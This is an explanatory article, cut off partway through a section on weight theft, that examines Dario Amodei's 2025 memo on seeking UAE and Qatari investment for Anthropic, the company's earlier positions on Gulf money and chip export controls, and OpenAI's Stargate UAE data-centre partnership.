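# Dario Amodei's 2025 memo on Gulf investment and OpenAI's partnership with the UAE

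## Why did AI companies turn to the Gulf, and where did Anthropic stand before July 2025?

In July 2025 the magazine WIRED published parts of an internal message in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, although the money would probably enrich "dictators". The message drew attention because nine months earlier Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* sets the two statements side by side, and *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) calls the plan an "ethical reversal". Anthropic's earlier statements and actions on Gulf money were more mixed than that phrase suggests.

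### The cost of staying at the frontier

Companies at the frontier, the level of the most capable AI models at a given time, rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model performs better as its size, its training data and the computation used to train it grow. Computation, or "compute", is the expensive part. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department, Anthropic wrote that American laboratories' training compute grows fivefold each year, while chips double in power only about every two years. That doubling is a factor of roughly 1.4 a year, so a laboratory that wants to keep pace has to use about three and a half times as many chips each year, or run them for longer.

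The submission also gives a price of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, at the time a standard AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, or some $23,500 each. At that rate, the chips for a data centre with 50,000 of them would cost nearly $1.2 billion, not counting the building, cooling or power. Sales do not remove the need for outside money. Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion from investors, partly to expand compute, when its run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a year) had already passed $47 billion.

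Sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, can repeatedly supply sums this large, as few private investors can. Saudi Arabia's fund alone held more than $900 billion in March 2024, when the kingdom was planning to put $40 billion into AI, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. Gulf governments also have abundant energy and control large tracts of land, which data centres need. Anthropic warned in its submission that some nations would offer "hundreds of billions, if not more" in investment and energy to American companies that built on their territory, and cited a Bloomberg article on data centres in the Middle East in a footnote to that sentence.

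In return, the Gulf governments want chips first of all. The best chips are American designs, and the US government decides who may buy them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed "bilateral horse-trading", with chip exports as leverage, among the Trump administration's policy options. The Gulf governments also want industries that will outlast oil, and perhaps a better reputation. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's reputation, partly through global events. Partnerships with admired technology companies would fit that strategy, though this is an inference.

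### Whose money it is

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, makes much of its AI investment through MGX, a state-backed company. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company and OpenAI's local partner, founded MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. Qatar invests through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA).

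Tahnoon thus oversees Emirati security, a leading Emirati AI company and a fund that buys shares in foreign AI companies. He holds these positions openly, but how he has used them is harder to establish, and the evidence varies in quality. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* collects the main evidence. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on users of a messaging app called ToTok. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, linked the app to Tahnoon through G42. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for whatever the government considered suspicious. Unlike Marczak's findings, which he made under his own name, this claim rests on a single anonymous account. G42 declined to comment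 to The Intercept.

The word "dictators" can be checked against both countries' well-documented political records. Freedom House, a research group in Washington, scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points and rates it "Not Free". Political parties are illegal, voters choose only part of an advisory body, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers. The UAE gets zero points for media freedom, the freedom of non-governmental organisations and judicial independence. Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) gives Qatar 25 points, mainly because its people face less illegitimate force and can speak a little more freely. But its emir holds all executive and legislative authority, and most of the population are noncitizens without political rights. Neither score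 had changed from the year before, so both describe the countries as they were when Amodei wrote. The United States scored 81, its lowest score ever, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*.

The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* also cite credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention, censorship and the repression of individuals in other countries by the UAE, and say the Emirati government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible. The *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* had a longer list that included arbitrary killing, cruel or degrading treatment and political prisoners. Since the 2024 edition records no significant change that year, the shorter list probably reflects a change in US reporting more than any improvement in the Emirates. In 2025 an Emirati court upheld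 the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial that Human Rights Watch considers unfair.

Amodei's word "dictator" is fair for both governments if it means a ruler whom nobody elected and nobody can lawfully remove. "Hereditary autocrats," of whom the UAE has seven, would be more exact.

### The FTX shares

Anthropic had faced the question of Gulf ownership sixteen months before the memo, over a sale of existing shares that would raise no money for the company. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had paid $500 million in 2021 for about 8 per cent of Anthropic. FTX collapsed in 2022, and in February 2024 an American judge allowed its estate to sell the shares to repay customers.

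On 22 March 2024, CNBC reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*. PYMNTS, also drawing on CNBC, reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela, both founders of the company, took no part in the talks with investors but had the right to challenge them. They told the bankers that they would not take Saudi money but would not object to other sovereign funds, including Mubadala.

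Several outlets carried the story, but all of them relied on a single CNBC report, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. Reuters asked FTX and Anthropic for comment for *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* and got no immediate reply. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* says that FTX, not Anthropic, turned the Saudis away. This looks like a mistake, because the article cites the same CNBC report and contradicts The Block's own earlier version.

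The court record includes the sale contract, Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which lists 24 buyers. The FTX company that held the shares signed it on the day of CNBC's report. The first buyer listed is "ATIC Third International Investment Company, LLC (Mubadala)", with 16,664,167 shares at $30.0045 each, for a total of almost exactly $500 million. This was 57 per cent of the shares in the sale. The next largest buyer, the trading firm Jane Street, bought a fifth as many. The estate later sold its last 15 million shares for more than $452 million, with the venture fund G Squared as the top buyer, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. Reuters gives FTX's whole holding as 7.84 per cent of Anthropic, so Abu Dhabi's portion works out at a little under 3 per cent of the company.

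The contract suggests that Anthropic had a say in the sale. The transfer documents include its consent to the sale and to the buyers becoming shareholders, so far as its existing agreements required consent. That fits the report that the founders could object. How much influence the buyers acquired is less clear. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that the shares carried no votes, but the contract does not confirm this. It describes the shares as Series B preferred stock and binds the buyers to an existing voting agreement whose terms it does not include.

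An arm of the Abu Dhabi state therefore bought into Anthropic in 2024, apparently without any objection from the founders. The proceeds of that sale went to FTX's creditors, whereas the 2025 memo proposed that Anthropic seek Gulf money for its own use. CryptoSlate connected the exclusion of Saudi buyers with the kingdom's relations with China and the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Whatever the reasons, Anthropic accepted a buyer from Abu Dhabi after ruling out Saudi ones, so it was judging security risks country by country and did not require buyers to come from a democracy.

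### "Machines of Loving Grace"

In October 2024, seven months after the FTX agreement, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay his critics would later quote against him. Most of it concerns the good that AI could do for health and prosperity, but he was gloomier about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect that AI would automatically favour democracy, and he expected it to make propaganda and surveillance, "both major tools in the autocrat's toolkit", much more effective. He therefore argued that democracies would have to be ahead when powerful AI arrived, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

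Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead to build military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually, even the adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

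The UAE and Qatar are hard to place in this scheme because they are autocracies but also partners of the United States. They could plausibly count among the countries offered a share of AI's benefits, but only in return for supporting the promotion of democracy, which hereditary rulers have little reason to do. The entente passage covers chips, supply chains and the distribution of benefits, but does not address who may own shares in the companies that build the models. A reader could therefore hold that Gulf investment broke no rule in the essay. Such investment is harder to reconcile with the essay's second purpose, since profits from AI would give more resources to governments that commit the abuses Amodei wanted to prevent.

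### Chips and data centres

Anthropic's position on chips was far more definite. In March 2025 it sent the White House policy proposals that favoured stronger export controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that this stance put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia. By then the debate in Washington centred on one rule.

In January 2025, as one of its last acts, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or "diffusion rule". Earlier controls had targeted China and a few other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the new rule covered the whole world and determined how many advanced chips a country could import, where companies could install them and how they had to secure them. Close allies faced few restrictions, while about two dozen countries under American arms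 embargoes, including China and Russia, remained almost entirely shut out. The rest, including the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, formed a middle tier with caps on their imports. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* counts about 150 countries in this tier. Buyers in these countries could order up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), and companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Brookings called the limits "byzantine" and predicted a cascade of unintended consequences.

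In April 2025, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule and tighten it. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower threshold for licence-free orders, because smugglers could place several orders just below the limit. It was willing to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres have more chips, but on conditions. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require the country to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote use of the chips by users in China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic did not single out the Gulf in this request, but the large data centres that Gulf states were planning were the kind the 50,000-chip threshold would cover.

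Besides smuggling, Anthropic feared that data centres would move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had, and that the United States could depend on foreign sites for its compute within three to five years. It argued that chips and electrical grid components were too scarce for anyone to build at full scale both in America and overseas. The argument depends largely on this scarcity, because a chip sent to Abu Dhabi means one fewer in Texas only while supply is short. Given the scarcity, Anthropic concluded that under the rule a country with AI ambitions could get large-scale compute only by investing in American infrastructure and complying with American controls. Three months before the memo leaked, Anthropic was therefore already telling the government that foreign money should come to the United States and that the chips should stay there. It was discussing investment in data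 centres rather than shares in an AI company, but it was treating foreign capital and the export of hardware as separate questions.

The administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Carnegie Endowment analysts had considered possible outcomes including a rewritten rule, repeal without replacement, and separate deals with individual governments. Deals in the Gulf followed immediately, with OpenAI and G42 announcing a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi that same month. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, shared Anthropic's worry about offshoring. They asked the administration to make sure that any new rule gave companies a reason to keep most of their compute for training frontier models in the United States, and that it set strict security requirements for data centres overseas. Anthropic again called for strict export controls in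 *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the White House strategy, which appeared in the same month as the leaked memo.

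## What did the memo say, and do its arguments hold?

Amodei sent the memo to his staff on Slack on 20 July 2025 (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*), two months after the US government dropped the diffusion rule. WIRED obtained the message and published excerpts, but the full text is not public. Debate about the memo has therefore relied on passages WIRED chose, which Amodei may have qualified in the unpublished parts.

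In the best-known phrase, "enrich dictators", only "dictators" is Amodei's word; "enrich" is WIRED's paraphrase. Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Not 'Thrilled' About It* puts only "dictators" in quotation marks, but The Decoder prints "enrich dictators" as if Amodei had written both words. The difference matters little, since he called the benefit to such people "a real downside" and added that he was "not thrilled about it".

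### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei's argument starts with the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more". He wrote that staying on the frontier without access to it would be "substantially harder", but not that it would be impossible.

Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", meaning money that buys a share of the profits but no say over technology, data centres or policy. The limit was meant to deny foreign investors leverage over Anthropic. He admitted that investors who might put in more money later would still have "some soft power", which would make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without giving way on some of the points he wanted to keep out of the deal. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without concessions, probably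 "many billions", and to "hold firm" if investors asked for them.

Amodei explained under the heading "Erosion of Standards" why Anthropic had fought against large data centres in the region. No central authority could block them, he argued, so there was a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". He wrote that Anthropic had failed to prevent this race and was now "stuck with it as an individual company". It had to make up some of the lost ground "while remaining less objectionable", as Kurko quotes him.

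Under another heading, "Comms Headaches", Amodei discussed the reaction he expected. He wrote that the media were "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". In his view, it is consistent for a company to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then, if the policy fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly do it too.

Some of the coverage contained errors that support Amodei's low opinion of the press. Kurko writes that Anthropic accepted a buyout of its stake in FTX, but FTX had owned a stake in Anthropic. Tangermann, in *So Much for Ethical AI*, reads "failed to prevent" as an accusation against the United States, although Amodei was describing Anthropic's own failure. Neither error affects the charge of hypocrisy, which still needs an answer.

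An Anthropic spokesperson told Benzinga that the company believes in "sharing the benefits of AI" and serves the Middle East commercially, in line with its usage policy. This reply was about customers and did not address the controversy over shareholders.

### Money, data centres and services

Amodei separated three kinds of dealing with the Gulf states, and most of the memo's logic depends on keeping them apart.

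| Dealing | Amodei's position | Reason | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Gulf money | Acceptable, with regret | It helps Anthropic stay at the frontier | Investors get no control |
| Building large data centres there | Opposed | It is dangerous to hand key AI hardware to authoritarian governments | None |
| Selling AI services there | A "pure positive" | Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of sharing AI's benefits | No local data centres, and enforcement of the usage policy |

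The ranking makes sense given what a government would still hold after a quarrel with Anthropic. A government hosting a large data centre could seize the machines or threaten to switch them off. A shareholder would keep its shares and their profits but could not use them to run a model. A customer would lose access as soon as Anthropic closed the account. Anthropic had already told the Commerce Department in April that foreign capital should come to America and the chips should stay there, so Amodei did not invent the distinction to excuse the new policy.

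"Pure positive" is too strong, though. A usage policy protects people only if the company can detect abuse and is willing to cut off the abuser, and a security service has reasons to hide what it does. Anthropic could also be less willing to cut off a customer with close ties to a shareholder. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the Abu Dhabi fund that would buy the shares and the AI company that might buy the services, so Anthropic could end up policing a customer whose chairman also decides whether to invest again.

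### The argument in steps

Amodei did not lay out his case formally. Put in order, with the unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. The Gulf states have $100 billion or more that AI companies could raise.
2. Without some of it, Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier.
3. It is good for the world, and not just for its owners, that Anthropic stays there.
4. Rivals will make deals in the Gulf whatever Anthropic does, because no rule stops them.
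5. Anthropic can take the money without giving the investors influence.
6. The benefit outweighs the harm of enriching autocrats.

Therefore Anthropic should seek the money.

The first premise holds, since Qatar's sovereign wealth fund alone was worth $524 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). But the size of the region's wealth matters less than how much of it Anthropic could accept. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* gives the company's valuation that summer as $61 billion. At that price, new investors putting in $100 billion would have owned 62 per cent of the enlarged company. A more realistic $5 billion would have bought about 8 per cent, and $10 billion about 14 per cent. The "many billions" that Amodei hoped to raise without conditions therefore matters more than the $100 billion, which mostly indicates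 how much money was available in the region.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Anthropic was unprofitable, and its rivals were raising enormous sums. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a newsletter issue from the week of the leak, mentions a $40 billion round at OpenAI and reports that Elon Musk's xAI was seeking another $12 billion. But Anthropic was unusually attractive to investors. Big Technology reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Investors outside the Gulf were also making billion-dollar investments. Transformer reports that two American firms, Founders Fund and Dragoneer, had each committed more than $1 billion to OpenAI's round. An extra group of rich bidders would still have helped Anthropic to raise more, or to sell fewer shares for the same money. This supports the claim that doing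 without Gulf money would be "harder", but falls well short of showing that the money was "necessary".

The third premise does not appear in anything WIRED quoted, but without it the memo is an ordinary business case. Anthropic has long justified its existence by arguing that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and therefore needs a company at or near the frontier. It has also acknowledged the risk that a safety-minded company may speed up the race it worries about. Most of the staff who received the memo presumably accepted the premise, since they chose to work at Anthropic. An outsider who rejects it has no reason to accept the memo's conclusion, even if the other steps are sound.

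Premise four was true in July 2025. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had travelled with President Trump to the Gulf in May, without anyone from Anthropic. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi government, had announced the purchase of 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and OpenAI had agreed to a 1-gigawatt data centre cluster on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But Amodei was responding to an advantage that his rivals expected to have, and much of it did not yet exist. OpenAI's American data centre programme, Stargate, also had Emirati backing, but the technology analyst Benedict Evans observed in *27 July 2025* (2025) that only one small data centre was being built that year.

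The last premise depends on how much richer Anthropic would make the Gulf's rulers. A fund that cannot buy Anthropic shares will buy something else, so the harm depends on the difference between the two returns. To take invented but not absurd numbers, suppose Qatar's fund invests $1 billion in Anthropic and triples it, when the same money would have grown by half elsewhere. The fund would be $1.5 billion richer than otherwise, a difference of about 0.3 per cent of its assets. That is a real gain, but it would change little about what the Qatari state can afford. Other benefits to the investor are harder to replace, such as respectability, which a company with a reputation for ethics can provide more than most.

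Amodei made this step look easier by arguing against an overly broad rule. "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is indeed a hopeless rule for a business, since any firm with many customers will serve some bad people. But his critics need only a narrower rule, such as refusing to sell shares to governments that imprison their peaceful opponents. A company could follow that rule and stay in business. It would lose those governments' investment, and the memo needed to address whether that loss was too great.

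### Asking for a ban and then joining in

Amodei answers the charge of hypocrisy by describing the Gulf as a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. The table illustrates this for two companies with made-up numbers. In each cell, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B makes Gulf deals |
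|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A makes Gulf deals** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by dealing than by holding back, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B deals, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both deal and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A ban with a penalty of more than one point would solve the problem, because each would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

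Company A therefore has good reason to lobby for the ban, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If the lobbying fails and B deals, A also has good reason to deal, since 2 is better than 1. Both decisions follow from the same preferences, so Amodei is right that they do not contradict each other. People who vote for a higher tax but do not make voluntary payments to the treasury reason in the same way. But a company that cared only about its own position would also lobby for the ban, so doing so is poor evidence that a company is acting on principle.

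The defence fails if the deals are wrong enough in themselves to outweigh the commercial gain. Suppose the wrong done by making a deal takes *c* points off a company's payoff. Once B has dealt, A gets 2 − *c* by joining in and 1 by abstaining, so joining in is better only if *c* is less than 1. For someone who thinks a company must never do business with a government that jails dissidents, *c* is larger than any commercial gain, so B's behaviour is irrelevant. Amodei conceded that *c* is above zero when he wrote of a real downside, but the table doesn't show that *c* is less than 1.

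The argument can also fail over time, because joining in may weaken the case for the ban. Suppose that dealing is worth one point a year to A, and that a ban would be worth one point a year for the next ten years. If a year's restraint raises the chance of a ban by more than 10 percentage points, restraint is in A's own interest. One company's example would rarely matter that much, but Anthropic was unusually prominent in this debate. By Transformer's account, it spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, against OpenAI's $620,000. The debate over chips was also still open. The White House plan published three days after Amodei's message endorsed chip export controls and proposed checking where chips end up. Nvidia had already attacked Anthropic that year for supporting stricter controls, and the leaked message about Gulf money gave opponents of those controls an easy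 retort.

A third difficulty is that "others do it" would excuse almost anything. If one relabelled the columns of the table "large data centres in the Gulf", the same reasoning would lead Anthropic to build them, since its rivals were doing so. Amodei rejected that conclusion, so he must have judged the moral and strategic harm of data centres to be too great and that of investment to be bearable. The argument depends on these judgements, and the failure of the ban adds only that abstaining had come to put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage.

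The defence also does not quite fit the case. Anthropic had publicly asked for limits on chips and data centres abroad. It had not asked Washington to stop AI companies from taking Gulf investment, and it had apparently accepted Abu Dhabi as a shareholder in 2024. Taking the money would therefore not be something it wanted banned. The memo's remark about making up for a disadvantage describes the plan better. Rivals gained from data centres that Anthropic considered dangerous, and Anthropic would compensate by taking money, which it considered merely regrettable. This answers the simplest charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that Amodei could not use the failed ban to justify the investment and had to show that it was tolerable on its own merits.

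### Soft power and the next cheque

Amodei himself had doubts about the remaining premise, the fifth. In one respect, money can be clearly separated from infrastructure. If Anthropic spends Qatari money on chips in Texas, the chips remain under American law and Qatari officials have no control over them. A contract can also deny an investor votes, a board seat and access to technical information.

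No contract can remove the company's hope of further investment. For example, a fund might have invested $2 billion in Anthropic and be considering another $5 billion. Anthropic wants to testify in favour of strict limits on chip exports to the fund's home country, but its executives guess that testifying would lower the chance of the second investment by 20 percentage points. The testimony would then reduce the expected investment by $1 billion. Nobody at the fund has to make a threat or even mention the subject. The executives may decide that the timing is bad, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell that decision from a sincere change of priorities.

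This creates a tension between the second premise and the fifth. The more Anthropic needs Gulf capital to stay at the frontier, the harder it is to refuse what the investors ask, but if it can refuse easily because it hardly needs the capital, it has less reason to take it. The plan works best if the money is useful but replaceable. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and existing backers, including Amazon and Google, suggest that it may have been in that position in 2025. However, the memo's reference to a significant disadvantage suggests that Anthropic needed the money more, and so was more exposed to pressure from investors.

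Amodei's safeguard was a resolution to resist investors' demands. In the passages WIRED quoted, he doesn't cap the Gulf's share of the company, require anyone outside management to approve concessions, or commit Anthropic to publishing the terms. Any of these would have made the resolution easier to trust, because he expected the pressure to grow with each funding round, and the people resisting it would be the ones who needed the money. Investors' conditions could also make it harder to accept Gulf money while keeping data centres out of the region. Gulf governments' other deals show that they want chips and local industry, so the Gulf investor offering the most money is likely to ask for what Amodei opposed.

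### Critics and defenders in 2025

Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, was the harshest of the early critics. He accused Amodei of "seeing the dollar signs" and concluded that Anthropic had joined an industry that was abandoning its ethics for infrastructure money. He reported the distinction between taking money and building data centres, but dismissed it too quickly as an attempt to "twist the narrative". A company that refuses to put its hardware under an autocrat's control has given up something valuable, and a critic who treats both kinds of deal alike gives companies no reason to refuse the worse one. Tangermann is more convincing about reputation. Anthropic had presented itself as more ethical than its competitors and had benefited from the comparison, so it could hardly complain when people held it to a higher standard.

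Kurko called the change an about-face but allowed that the dilemma might be unavoidable. Whether it was an about-face depends on why Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024. Evans writes that it did so on human rights grounds, which would make the new policy very hard to reconcile with the old one. Reports from the time gave national security as the reason, and GZERO Media's *Oil money meets AI* noted that G42 had recently cut its ties with China, a choice no Saudi firm had yet faced. The national security explanation is better supported than Evans's, but it is less admirable, because it implies that the treatment of dissidents had never been the deciding factor.

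Evans came closest to defending the decision. He described a race for capital in which Amodei has to keep up if others are willing to take the money. This is a persuasive account of the pressure on Amodei, and it explains why moral criticism of one company was unlikely to change much while the rules stayed the same. It is weaker as a justification. Amodei evidently believed that a company in this race could still refuse some offers, since he was declining to follow his rivals into Gulf data centres despite what he called a significant disadvantage.

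## What did OpenAI agree to with the UAE, and how did it defend it?

By May 2025, OpenAI had both taken Emirati money and agreed to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, two kinds of dealing that Amodei's memo would later try to keep separate. The investment came first, when Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. Three months later, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* named MGX, SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI as the initial shareholders in Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Abu Dhabi was helping to pay for data centres in the United States, which is how Anthropic would soon recommend using foreign money.

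### From Texas to Abu Dhabi

On 7 May 2025, with Stargate's first site under way in Texas, OpenAI (2025) introduced "OpenAI for Countries", a programme for governments that wanted similar infrastructure at home. OpenAI would help them build data centres, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs and raise a fund for start-ups. The partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it had to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off.

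The UAE was the first partner. In mid-May President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The project was based on a new technology agreement between the two governments, with G42 leading a consortium that included American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). On 22 May OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, which would use one of the campus's five gigawatts. Sheikh Tahnoon attended the ceremony, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

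| Part of the project | Planned power | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 0.2 GW | Due by the end of the year |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | Likely to move to several sites, according to unnamed sources |

G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the partners' press release, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that G42 also pays for the buildings, and that in May 2025 the partners had settled the details of only the first 200 megawatts. The chips, whoever owns them, will therefore be on Emirati land in buildings that an Emirati company financed.

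In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI described the deal as "dual investments" because the UAE would also put money into Stargate's American sites, but it did not name a sum. The UAE had promised earlier that year to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, so it is hard to tell how much new money the deal brought.

### Training models or running them

A large cluster can train models or run them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

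OpenAI's public statements about Stargate UAE suggest that the site is meant for inference rather than training. In their press release, the partners promised "low latency inferencing", meaning answers with little delay. OpenAI also stressed how many people the site could serve, which has no bearing on training. In a paper on the security of OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI listed keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle. It could hardly follow that principle if it moved its largest training runs to Abu Dhabi.

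Amodei wrote in his memo that the typical rival appeared to think it was fine to put its largest training runs in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's published plans do not support this, although he may have known of unpublished ones. He had better grounds for worrying that the UAE site could be used for training. OpenAI did not rule out training in its announcement, Nvidia's GB300 systems can handle both training and inference, and a full gigawatt would have been ample power for any training run of 2025.

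Emirati money, available power and the government's wish to keep its data in the country are more convincing reasons for the location than the promise of little delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 0.13 seconds for the round trip between Abu Dhabi and Texas, which are about 13,000 kilometres apart. Few people would notice that delay in an answer that takes several seconds to write.

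### American technology or Chinese

OpenAI's main argument is that other countries will build AI infrastructure in any case, and those that cannot get it from America will turn to a Chinese alternative. In a June 2025 paper, OpenAI (2025) described China as "advancing its autocratic version of AI" and determined to lead the world by 2030. Two months later, in *Open weights and AI for all*, OpenAI wrote of supporting a global build-out on "US-led rails". The phrase implies that once a country's ministries and companies have built their systems on American chips and models, switching suppliers will be costly.

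The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This resembles the intergovernmental agreement that Anthropic proposed in April 2025 as a condition for hosting more than 50,000 American chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, the first 200 megawatts of the UAE project would run about 100,000 chips. Anthropic was thus willing to accept clusters of this size under a strict enough agreement, but Amodei's memo three months later opposed them outright.

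The value of the concession depends on what the UAE would otherwise have done. Chinese chipmakers could barely meet demand at home in 2025, so an Emirati threat to buy a gigawatt of Chinese hardware would not have been very credible. Supporters of the deal can plausibly reply that China will catch up and that buyers tend to stay with the technology they start with. That is a reason to sell the UAE some American computing services, but it doesn't determine how much hardware should be located there. A promise to cut "AI ties" is also hard to check, since it could cover anything from buying servers to employing Chinese researchers.

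The deal also makes each side dependent on the other. Washington can stop the supply of chips, and Emirati agencies that come to rely on OpenAI's models would suffer if the company withdrew them. The UAE controls the land, the electricity and the police. OpenAI's exposure is still modest. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, less than 5 per cent of the more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments that OpenAI had, according to a report cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If OpenAI lost a cluster of that size, it could move users to other sites, with slower service or tighter limits. Losing a site that held a large part of its capacity would be far more serious, so the UAE's leverage grows as more capacity is built there.

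Ownership adds to this leverage. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both OpenAI's landlord and one of its investors, and OpenAI still needs investors. In October 2026 it was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock over a $30 billion round, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 2 November OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, and four days later unnamed sources told Bloomberg that $11 billion had arrived, with up to $9 billion more to follow. The sources did not name the investors, so it is not publicly known whether MGX was among them, and the timing does not show that the agreements helped secure the money. But OpenAI was selling services to companies in Tahnoon's group while asking another of his companies for capital, a more complicated relationship than the one in which Amodei had warned of soft power.

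### Stolen weights and diverted chips

Limiting the site to inference would not remove the risk of theft. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load its weights onto machines there, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without OpenAI's controls. In November 2026 an Abu Dhabi government project was using OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. At least some OpenAI weights are therefore almost certainly in the country already, whether at Stargate UAE or in another data centre.

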